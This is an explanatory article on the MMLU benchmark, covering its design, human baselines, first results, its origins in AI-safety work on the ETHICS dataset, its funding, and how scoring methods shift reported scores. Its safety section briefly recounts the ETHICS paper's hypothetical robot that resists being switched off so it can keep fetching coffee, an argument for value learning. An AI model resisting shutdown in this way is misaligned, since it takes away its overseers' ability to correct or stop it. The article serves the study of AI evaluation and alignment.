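# MMLU: how a test built by AI safety researchers became the standard score for language models

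## What MMLU is and what it replaced

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with four options per question. Seven researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other American universities released it in September 2020 and reported the first results in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Several of them worked on AI safety and had safety reasons for building the test. For about three years, MMLU was the score that developers put first when they launched a model.

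A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Researchers measure its size by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, including all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a large part of the web. A model acquires most of its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or contract law during pretraining.

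Until about 2020, researchers usually followed pretraining with fine-tuning, further training on solved examples of the one task they wanted the model to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. The paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and showed that a model of that size could often do a task without fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt (the text the model receives), followed by a new question for the model to complete. This does not change the model's parameters. A test with no solved examples is zero-shot, and one with five, the usual number for MMLU, is 5-shot.

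Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU is a benchmark that grew out of dissatisfaction with two earlier ones.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks and averaged the results into a single score. Each task concerns one sentence or a pair of sentences. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a line from a film review is positive or negative, whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another.

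The best average score on GLUE at launch was 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports a best score of 83.9 as of May 2019 and a human score of 87.1. By early July, a little over a year after GLUE's launch, a model had scored 88.4, above the human score.

GLUE's makers already had a successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six more chosen for difficulty. They wanted tasks that existing systems could not do but most college-educated English speakers could, and they excluded anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes or scientific papers. Humans scored 89.8. The team's own best system scored 71.5, and the team expected the gap to be hard to close.

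Most of the gap between models and people on SuperGLUE closed in five months. A model called T5 scored 88.9 in October 2019 (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). Microsoft's DeBERTa was the first to pass the human average, scoring 89.9 on December 29, 2020 (*DeBERTa*, 2020), after MMLU had been released. So when Hendrycks and colleagues called SuperGLUE performance "essentially human-level" in September 2020, models had roughly matched the human average but not passed it. The AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report on AI, pointed out that passing the average did not mean that models beat people on every SuperGLUE task. Humans had perfect scores on two of the eight tasks, and DeBERTa did not.

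The human scores were also less reliable than they looked. Nangia and Bowman's annotators were crowd workers who learned each GLUE task from brief instructions and 20 practice examples, while the models trained on up to 393,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT, then one of the leading models, to at most 500 training examples per task, its average score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found similar problems in SuperGLUE. The human score on one task was based on 3% of the test questions, workers on another earned $3.60 an hour, and some of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous.

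People still drew broad conclusions from the scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, observed that GLUE and SuperGLUE had become markers of progress for the whole field of language processing.

Hendrycks and colleagues observed that models were matching or beating people on one benchmark after another but remained far below people at understanding language as a whole. They reasoned that the benchmarks were leaving something out, and suggested it was knowledge. Pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of specialised material, but existing tests examined almost none of it, and SuperGLUE excluded it on purpose. Newer tests of "commonsense" measured abilities that, in their words, "almost every child has", and models were nearing human performance on those too.

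The inference is reasonable, but models may instead have matched people on GLUE so quickly because fine-tuning on thousands of examples lets a model exploit quirks of a dataset. Brown and colleagues warned that, for this reason, a fine-tuned model's nominally human-level score may exaggerate its real ability at the task. MMLU differed from GLUE in both respects, because it tested subjects that people have to study and came without a large training set.

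Hendrycks and colleagues justified the lack of a training set by comparing models with people, who don't learn the law from practice tests alone. Fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available anyway, while legal encyclopedias run to well over a hundred volumes. In their view, a model should learn law by reading during pretraining, and the test should then measure how much it had retained and could use.

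### The questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free sources online. Many are practice questions for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination, used for admission to American graduate schools, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Others come from undergraduate courses or from study questions for readers of Oxford University Press books. Some fields appear at more than one level. For example, High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, while Professional Psychology uses practice material for the psychologists' licensing exam.

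The 57 subjects fall into four groups:

- STEM has 19 subjects, among them abstract algebra, college physics, computer security and machine learning.
- The humanities have 13. Besides history, philosophy and world religions, they include law and two subjects on morality.
- The social sciences have 12, such as econometrics, sociology and US foreign policy.
- "Other" has 13. Medicine, nutrition, accounting and marketing are here, along with a subject called Miscellaneous.

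A College Biology question illustrates the middle of the range. One person in 400 has a cancer caused by a fully recessive gene variant, and the population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, a textbook condition under which gene frequencies stay constant. The question asks what share of people carry the variant but are not expected to fall ill, and the options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. Affected people have two copies, so the frequency of the variant is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20. Carriers have one copy of the variant and one normal copy, so their share is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, which is 38/400. A student who forgets to double gets 19/400, and one who gives the frequency of the variant itself chooses 20/400. The question requires a remembered rule and a short calculation, while many others require only recall, such as when in pregnancy morning sickness usually occurs.

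MMLU uses multiple-choice questions because a program can mark a letter from A to D, whereas free-form writing is hard to grade and had no standard measure of quality.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three parts. The development set has five questions per subject, which serve as the solved examples in few-shot prompts. A validation set of 1,540 is there for adjusting settings. The test set, on which the score rests, has 14,079, with at least 100 in every subject. (These figures add up to 15,904, four fewer than the total in the paper.)

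### Two human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reference points for people, and they are very far apart.

The lower figure is 34.5%, the accuracy of workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Blind guessing gives 25%. The workers' score confirms that the questions need study, but it is otherwise a poor measure of human ability, since hardly anyone has studied subjects as different as virology, accounting and jurisprudence.

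The upper figure, 89.8%, is an estimate of expert performance, not a score anyone achieved on the test. For subjects taken from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% on the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they called an educated guess. They present the result as an approximation, but the method is too rough to justify the decimal place. The figure is closer to the average score of a panel with a top candidate for each subject than to the score of any one person.

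"Human level" therefore meant mostly the performance of crowd workers after a short briefing on GLUE and SuperGLUE, but on MMLU it came to mean that of a partly hypothetical committee of near-best exam candidates. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluation generally need more rigour and transparency before anyone can compare people and models meaningfully. Both MMLU figures are examples of this problem. The higher figure is also harder to interpret because some answers in MMLU's key are wrong.

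### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly tested two systems, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA. They tested GPT-3 in four sizes, with few-shot prompts. UnifiedQA is a single question-answering system that its developers had trained on four question formats (*UnifiedQA*, 2020), so it had been trained extensively to answer questions, though not on MMLU's questions. The scores below are percentages.

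| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
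| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

On MMLU, the three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored about as well as random guessing, while the largest, with 175 billion, scored almost 19 points above chance. On older benchmarks, small models had started well above chance and improved more gradually with size.

UnifiedQA beat the largest GPT-3 model with about a sixteenth of the parameters. A 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA scored 43.7%, about the same as GPT-3 with 175 billion, and even one with 60 million scored about 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that size was a key component and that fine-tuning also helped. From the first results, MMLU scores depended partly on how much a model had been trained to answer questions, as well as on its knowledge.

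Performance varied widely by subject. GPT-3 scored highest on US foreign policy (69%) and lowest on college chemistry (26%), while UnifiedQA reached 82.5% on marketing. Neither model reached the estimated expert level in any subject. Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were scientific or mathematical ones that involve calculation. The subjects people find harder were not always harder for GPT-3, which scored 47.4% on college medicine, 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, GPT-3 correctly stated the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but then gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Scores were also especially low on two subjects that don't centre on calculation, professional law and Moral Scenarios, in which the model judges whether everyday acts are clearly wrong.

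GPT-3's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. Its average confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the option it chose, differed from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct number is 46, in 23 pairs.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the test. By estimates at the time, a model ten times larger needed about five times as much training text, and people have written far less about obscure branches of knowledge than about everyday life. The team also tried specialised data. They fine-tuned a small model, RoBERTa, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on professional law. It scored 36.1% when they also pretrained it on 1.6 million summaries of court cases before fine-tuning. They took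 this as a sign that more text on a subject might not be enough, although a model with 125 million parameters was a weak basis for predicting how models a thousand times larger would behave. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". By mid-2024, less than four years later, the leading models scored about 88%, though by then developers had changed much more than the size of their models.

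## Why safety researchers built it

Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, was a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Before MMLU, he worked on ETHICS, a dataset for testing whether a language model can predict people's moral judgements. ETHICS was a project in alignment, the branch of AI safety that tries to make systems act on human values and intentions. There is good evidence that ETHICS led to MMLU's questions on law and morality. The evidence that safety concerns shaped the other 52 subjects is much weaker, and most of it dates from years later.

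### Hendrycks's account

Hendrycks gave his fullest account in a September 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He had been making a benchmark of ethical understanding, but models were "starting to do okay at it", so he looked for a harder test of the same thing. He chose criminal law and tort law, which deals with wrongs such as negligence. Models struggled with the legal questions he collected. He then decided to add "pretty much any exam that people give humans", and he and his colleagues spent about a month copying and pasting questions. By his rough estimate, MMLU has 2,000 legal questions, about an eighth of the total.

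Legal questions can require some of the same reasoning as ethical ones. In one of MMLU's sample questions, a neighbour's party keeps a man awake the night before his bar exam. He fires a gun through the neighbour's window, aiming at the ceiling because he wants to damage the house without hurting anyone, but the bullet kills a guest. To identify his crime, a test-taker has to consider what he intended and how reckless he was, as in a moral judgement, and also know the legal definitions.

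In the same interview Hendrycks repeated the MMLU paper's argument that models had outgrown tests of English and needed a test of knowledge. He also complained that academics preferred to underclaim and punished anyone who said models had common sense. Someone with no worries about AI's dangers could make the same argument for measuring it accurately. He recalled that researchers in language processing were unenthusiastic about MMLU because they expected it to reward memorisation.

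Hendrycks was recalling events from four years earlier, after the test had become famous. What the team wrote at the time supports his account of the step from ethics to law. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS in August 2020, a month before MMLU, and suggested tests of legal knowledge as future research. The main evidence for the step from law to every other exam is his recollection.

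### The ETHICS dataset

ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four parts draw on ideas from moral philosophy:

- In the part on justice, a model judges whether someone has a reasonable ground for treating another person differently, or for claiming that a person deserves something.
- The part on duties includes requests and excuses. If someone asks you to walk the dog, "the dog is sick" is a reasonable excuse, and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not.
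- For virtue, the model decides whether a character trait, such as bravery, fits a person's behaviour in a short story.
- For well-being, it ranks situations by how pleasant they would be for the person in them.

The fifth part covers commonsense morality. A narrator describes something they did, and the model predicts whether most people would call it clearly wrong. Crowd workers wrote the short stories and were told to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The team kept a short story if at least four out of five other workers agreed on the answer. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong, and the team kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS therefore measures whether a model knows widely shared moral judgements, not whether it can resolve a real dilemma. The workers who supplied those judgements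 were American, Canadian and British, though annotators in India gave the expected answer on 93.9% of the commonsense questions.

The team called the first results "low but promising". On commonsense morality, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-3 scored 73.3% after seeing a few examples, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that the team fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 90.4%. RoBERTa-large fell to 63.4% on a harder version, from which the team had removed examples that were easy for small models. Across all five parts, the best model averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on the hard one. Models were starting to do well on the easier material, as Hendrycks remembered, but they still had much room to improve on ETHICS when he moved on to law.

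The ETHICS paper explained why such a dataset should matter for alignment. People's values include countless preferences that nobody has written down. A system with an incomplete version of these values might follow its instructions too literally, as happened when King Midas was granted his wish for gold. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that a model could learn human values from text and eventually act as a "bulwark" against both problems, for example by helping another AI system tell good actions from bad.

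They made a similar case for law. They argued that a list of rules could not anticipate every way an AI system might fail, so the system would have to understand concepts such as the care a reasonable person would take. So by August 2020, the team already regarded legal understanding as part of alignment.

### How ETHICS entered MMLU

MMLU has two subjects on morality. Moral Disputes covers what philosophers have argued about topics such as addiction and the death penalty. Moral Scenarios reuses the format of the short commonsense stories in ETHICS. In the instructions that accompany MMLU's code, Hendrycks and colleagues ask users to cite ETHICS because MMLU draws on it.

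Each question in Moral Scenarios pairs two stories. In one example, the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first story and in the suburbs in the second. The four options are the possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong", and the right answer is that only the second act is wrong.

Pairing the stories made the task harder for reasons that have little to do with morality. GPT-3 judged 73.3% of single stories correctly on ETHICS. If it had judged MMLU's stories equally well, and its mistakes had been independent of each other, it would have got both stories right in about 54% of pairs (0.733 × 0.733). Even in the worst case, with no more than one mistake in any pair, it would have scored about 47%. Its actual score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the mix of stories differed between the two tests, but the gap is large.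 Most likely GPT-3 had trouble judging two stories at once and matching the result to a letter. The MMLU team noticed a similar problem with UnifiedQA, whose score they said was substantially hurt by the task's format.

### Safety in the MMLU paper

The MMLU team nevertheless treated the low scores on law and morality as a safety problem. In the abstract they called these "socially important subjects", and in the conclusion they introduced the near-random results on them with the word "worryingly". They wrote that models were notably poor at predicting what people approve and disapprove of, and that high performance on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios was "crucial" for aligning future systems with human values. They said future research should "especially aim to increase accuracy on these tasks".

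This is the clearest statement of a safety motive in the paper. The reasoning is that a system can't reliably respect people's values if it doesn't know what they are. That seems right, but a system may know that an act is wrong and do it anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded in the ETHICS paper that their work was "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI. In 2023 Hendrycks and others released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that addresses this gap by putting models into text adventure games and recording how they behave, including whether they lie or treat other characters as a means to an end.

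Asking for higher accuracy also meant, in effect, asking for more capable models. The team wanted models to learn law during pretraining, along with everything else, so progress on the two "crucial" subjects would likely bring progress on the rest. The paper doesn't discuss whether this broader progress would be good, although Hendrycks later co-wrote a framework for judging such side effects of safety research. Models have since learned most of what MMLU tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% overall in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

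The other result relevant to safety was about calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The MMLU team wrote that people should not trust a model's predictions unless it is well calibrated, and GPT-3 was not. Its confidence and accuracy differed by up to 24 points when it saw no solved examples. With a few examples in the prompt, the largest gap shrank to 14 points, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects rose from 0.63 to 0.81.

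Calibration matters to anyone who asks a model for medical or legal advice and needs to know when it is guessing. Hendrycks had already worked on the problem, and in 2017 he published a method for detecting when a neural network is likely to be wrong. But the MMLU score counts only correct answers, so developers who wanted a higher score had no reason to improve calibration.

### Signs of a more general aim

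The rest of the MMLU paper reads like ordinary benchmark research. The team presented MMLU mainly as a broad test that would show researchers where models were weak and give "a clearer picture of state-of-the-art capabilities". They did not appeal to catastrophic risk or suggest that AI systems might escape human control.

Mostly the same people wrote the ETHICS paper in the same summer as the MMLU paper and presented it at the same conference. The ETHICS paper lists "value learning", "human preferences" and "alignment" as its keywords, while the MMLU paper lists "few-shot" and "multitask". Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have regarded MMLU as a general measuring tool with some value for safety. They may have left safety out of the MMLU paper to suit a sceptical audience, but that seems less likely, because they had just discussed robots that resist being switched off in the ETHICS paper,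 which was for the same audience.

The team's next project, a mathematics benchmark, also suggests this, because mathematical skill has no special connection with human values. Models had done especially badly on scientific and mathematical subjects, and Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that this led the group to build MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions.

In *A.I. Has a Measurement Problem*, a New York Times column of April 2024, Kevin Roose reported Hendrycks as saying that MMLU was never meant for bragging rights. Roose wrote that Hendrycks had been alarmed by the speed of AI progress and wanted researchers to take it more seriously. This motive is compatible with the September interview, since a test that captured models' real abilities would also show how fast they were improving. The 2020 paper offers little support for it, however. The team reported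 a sudden jump with the largest GPT-3 model, but they put more weight on how far it remained from expert level and doubted that larger models alone would close the gap. Readers in 2020 could easily have found the results reassuring.

### The authors and their funding

Five of MMLU's seven authors also worked on ETHICS: Hendrycks, Collin Burns, Steven Basart, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Andy Zou and Mantas Mazeika joined them for MMLU. Steinhardt and Song, both Berkeley professors, supervised Hendrycks's doctorate. Basart was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, and Burns was an undergraduate at Columbia who worked with Steinhardt, according to *(ETHICS) : Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (2020), a blog summary of the ETHICS paper. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that works on alignment, listed both MMLU and ETHICS among its researchers' conference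 papers (CHAI, 2020).

Some of the money came from people worried about AI. Hendrycks held a fellowship that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, ran as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy chose the ten students in its 2020 class from more than 380 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's "long-term, large-scale impacts" a central focus of their research. The National Science Foundation, the American government agency that funds basic research, also gave Hendrycks a graduate fellowship and supported the project with a larger grant.

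Open Philanthropy had also given Berkeley $1,111,000 in December 2019 for three years of research under Steinhardt on potential risks from AI. The grant text, as Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* reproduces it, mentions robustness and value learning but not tests of general knowledge. The MMLU team did not list this grant as a source of support. They did thank the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, for paying for the ETHICS dataset. The funding therefore shows that Hendrycks and Steinhardt had convinced funders of their interest in AI risk by 2020, but not that anyone paid for MMLU as a safety project.

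Hendrycks's interest in safety went back further. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wrote his first paper, in 2016, to show that he could do ordinary AI research before he got "into the safety stuff". That paper introduced a component that many language models now use. He later became director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit founded in 2022, and in 2023 he organised a public statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he also advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI. xAI was founded in 2023, so it can't have influenced MMLU's design.

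In interviews, Hendrycks has explained his own reasons but not those of his six co-authors. Several of them stayed in or near AI safety. Steinhardt later commissioned forecasts of MMLU scores, Burns did alignment research at OpenAI, and Zou worked with Hendrycks on ways to stop models from producing harmful material. But their later careers are weak evidence of their motives in 2020. Steinhardt's 2019 grant shows that he was already working on AI risk, but Burns and Zou were students at the time and may have become interested in safety partly through working on ETHICS and MMLU.

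## How an MMLU score is produced

Hendrycks and colleagues released the questions with a program that turns a model's output into a score. Developers and outside testers have since written their own versions of the program, and the same model's score can differ by several points between versions.

### The original procedure

The program handles each test question as follows:

1. It starts the prompt with a subject line, such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics."
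2. It adds the five solved examples from that subject's development set.
3. It adds the test question with its four options and ends the prompt with "Answer:".
4. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer.
5. It checks that letter against the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

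A model might give B a probability of 12%, give the other three letters less, and spread the rest over ordinary words. The program would record B as the answer, although the model might well have written something else if asked to continue the text. The solved examples make this less likely by showing the model that a letter should come next. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without them and 43.9% with five.

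Blind guessing gives 25%, so the raw score overstates a model's knowledge. The usual correction is (score − 25) / 75, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It lowers GPT-3's 43.9% to 25.2% and the estimated expert score of 89.8% to 86.4%. GPT-3 therefore did about as well as someone who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. Test-takers can often rule out an option or two, so the corrected figure is a rough estimate of knowledge.

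Developers almost always report the raw MMLU score, without correcting for guessing. A later leaderboard did correct for guessing on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question. In the forum post *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user asked why the leaderboard gave a Llama 2 model 9.57 when they had measured 18.61%. The leaderboard subtracts the 10 points expected from guessing and divides by the remaining 90, and (18.61 − 10) / 90 is 9.57%.

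### Other ways to get an answer

Many testers now let the model write its answer and then look for a letter in the text. Mai and Liang (2024) give one reason in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*: some companies don't reveal their models' token probabilities. HELM is a Stanford project that tests many models with the same software. In Inspect Evals' *MMLU*, the version for the British government's testing software, the model must reply in the form "ANSWER: C". A model tested this way can lose marks for ignoring the format. Mai and Liang had to add an instruction for Claude 3, which otherwise replied in full sentences.

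A program can also score the text of each option instead of its letter. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens, usually divides by the length to avoid penalizing long answers, and picks the option with the highest result. In a variant called cloze scoring, the program attaches each option to the question separately and measures how probable it is as a continuation, so the four options never appear together in the prompt.

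*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 11 models that anyone can download. Yi-34B scored 73.4% when the program compared letters, 59.5% when it compared the text of options that the model could see, and 49.3% with cloze scoring. In cloze scoring, the model can't compare the options because it doesn't see them together, and the result also depends on how common each option's wording is.

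Another method is chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. EvalScope, another testing program, uses a prompt with instructions to think step by step and put the letter of the answer on the last line. Chain of thought helps most when a question needs several steps of calculation, which a model has to do without writing anything down under the original procedure.

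Meta gave results for both methods in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% with five examples and 73.0% with chain of thought and no examples. The gain was smaller for the 405-billion-parameter model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly lower with chain of thought.

The choice of method can make a published score hard to reproduce. In *Challenges in Reproducing LLM Evaluation Results*, Feinn (2024) tried to reproduce the 73.0% and got between 61.0% and 68.3%, depending on the prompt. The highest-scoring prompt didn't ask for reasoning, so the fairer comparison is with Meta's 69.4%, which is only about a point higher.

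Testers can also sample several chains of thought for each question and take the most common answer. Google used 32 samples per question when it launched Gemini Ultra. Voting removes mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but not those it makes most of the time.

### Three programs and one LLaMA model

In early 2023 Meta published an MMLU score of about 63% for the largest version of its first LLaMA model. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, showed a much lower score. Hugging Face ran the same models through three programs and published an explanation in June 2023, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

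The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters, and HELM's program had the model write a letter. The leaderboard relied on the Evaluation Harness, software from the nonprofit EleutherAI, which at that time compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of the letter and the text after it. All three gave the models five solved examples. These are some of the scores, in percent:

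| Model | Original program | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B lost almost 15 points under the Harness, and Falcon-40B, which had been well behind it, took first place. The weakest models scored higher under the Harness. Falcon-7B, for example, was at chance when it had to choose a letter, but about 10 points above chance when the program scored whole answers. Perhaps it recognised some correct answers but had not learned to match them to letters.

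The programs also worded their prompts differently. The Harness, for example, left out the subject line and put "Choices:" before the options. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, though Alzahrani and colleagues found that small wording changes had little effect on their own. EleutherAI's volunteers revised the Harness to match the original program, and Hugging Face began to recalculate the leaderboard.

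### The order of the options and the wording of the prompt

A person who knows an answer should get it right whether it is option A or option C. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested whether the same is true of ten open models by shuffling the options in every question. They gave credit only if a model was right both in the original order and after shuffling. Under this rule, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon-40B-Instruct's from 54.7% to 39.8%.

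Much of the drop comes from the stricter rule, which removes most lucky guesses. Under the assumptions of the guessing correction, a model that scores 80.3% knows 73.7% of the answers and guesses the other 26.3%. It would guess right both times on a sixteenth of those, for a total of 75.4%, almost exactly what Llama scored. The same calculation predicts 43.4% for Falcon, 3.6 points above its result. By this rough estimate, guessing explains all of Llama's drop and about three quarters of Falcon's, and the rest of Falcon's drop comes from sensitivity to order.

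Alzahrani and colleagues showed the sensitivity more directly by putting the correct answer in the same position throughout the test. Llama-2-7B, which normally scored 41.8%, scored 66.4% when the answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D, evidently because it was biased toward A. The much stronger Yi-34B still ranged from 66.2% to 78.1% depending on the position. In the released test the correct answers are spread fairly evenly, from 23% at A to 27% at D, so a bias toward one letter gains a model little and makes it miss many questions with a different answer.

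Some of the 11 models also moved by as many as eight places in the rankings when Alzahrani and colleagues changed the labels, the position of the right answer or the scoring method. Yi-6B dropped from third to seventh or eighth under two of the changes. By contrast, removing the subject's name from the prompt, or ending it with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", changed no model's score by more than half a point when the prompt included five examples. Taking the examples from a different subject usually lowered scores by about two points.

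Newer models have the same problem. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, ran 12 open models through 26 set-ups on 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests. Google's gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the set-up. It came first in 16 set-ups, and a smaller model, qwen3-14b, came first in eight. Changing the answer labels from letters to digits could alone reverse which of the two scored higher.

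Parupudi also counted how many questions a model got right under every variant of a single choice. The average was 60% across six orders of the options, 40% across four prompt formats and 31% across three scoring set-ups, so changing the scoring method lowered the share most even though it had the fewest variants. The lowest scores need caution because Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from replies that the program couldn't read, and two of the three scoring set-ups used cloze scoring, which suits chat models badly. The results also pool MMLU with the other tests, so the size of the effect on MMLU alone may differ.

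### Averaging over questions or over subjects

Once every question is marked, the tester can average the marks in two ways. The micro average, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, gives every question equal weight. The macro average is the average of the 57 subject scores. The staff of the Open LLM Leaderboard said in the discussion *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) that they used the macro average.

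The choice matters because the subjects differ greatly in size. The released test files have 14,042 questions, slightly fewer than the 14,079 in the paper. Alzahrani and colleagues counted 1,534 in Professional Law, 895 in Moral Scenarios, and only 100 in many other subjects. The two large subjects make up 17.3% of the score (2,429 of 14,042) when questions have equal weight, but 3.5% (2 of 57) when subjects do. If a model improved by 20 points on both and nowhere else, its overall score would rise by 3.5 points under the first method and 0.7 under the second.

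The effect on real models is usually smaller. Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* reports question averages of 65.6%, 79.0% and 85.4% for the base versions of its three Llama 3.1 models, which had only been pretrained. The model card on Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives subject averages of 66.7%, 79.3% and 85.2%. Averaging over subjects instead of questions raised the smallest model's score by 1.1 points and lowered the largest model's by 0.2.

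### HELM's reruns

Mai and Liang wanted scores that people could compare, so they ran 25 models through all 57 subjects in 2024. They used the same five examples for every model and had each model write a letter. They kept the prompts identical except where a model's interface or habits made that impossible, mainly for Claude, and published every prompt and answer. Here are six of the results, in percent:

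| Model | Developer's figure | HELM's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |

The full set included eight closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. All eight scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 open models scored half a point higher than reported on average, and Mistral 7B was the only one to lose more than 0.2 points. The developers' figures put PaLM 2 ahead of Llama 3 70B, and Claude 2.1 ahead of Mixtral 8x22B, but HELM's scores reversed both rankings.

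Exaggeration by companies is only one possible explanation for the pattern. A developer can legitimately choose prompts that suit its own model, and a standard prompt may work poorly for some models. Google and OpenAI had also tested internal versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-4 that outsiders couldn't use. Mai and Liang couldn't tell which explanation was right because many developers had not published enough about their prompts.

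Even HELM has published two kinds of MMLU score. Its smaller leaderboard, HELM Lite, used only five of the 57 subjects, so a model's MMLU score there often differs from its score on all 57.

### What a one-point difference means

If one developer reports 88% and another 89%, part of the difference could be luck in which questions ended up in the test. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if Hendrycks and colleagues had collected a different set of similar questions. For a score of 88% on 14,042 questions, it is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 14,042), or 0.27 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±0.5 points. Testing software reports similar values. For example, vLLM's test results page *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* lists a standard error of 0.37 points for a score of 68.67%, and the formula gives 0.39.

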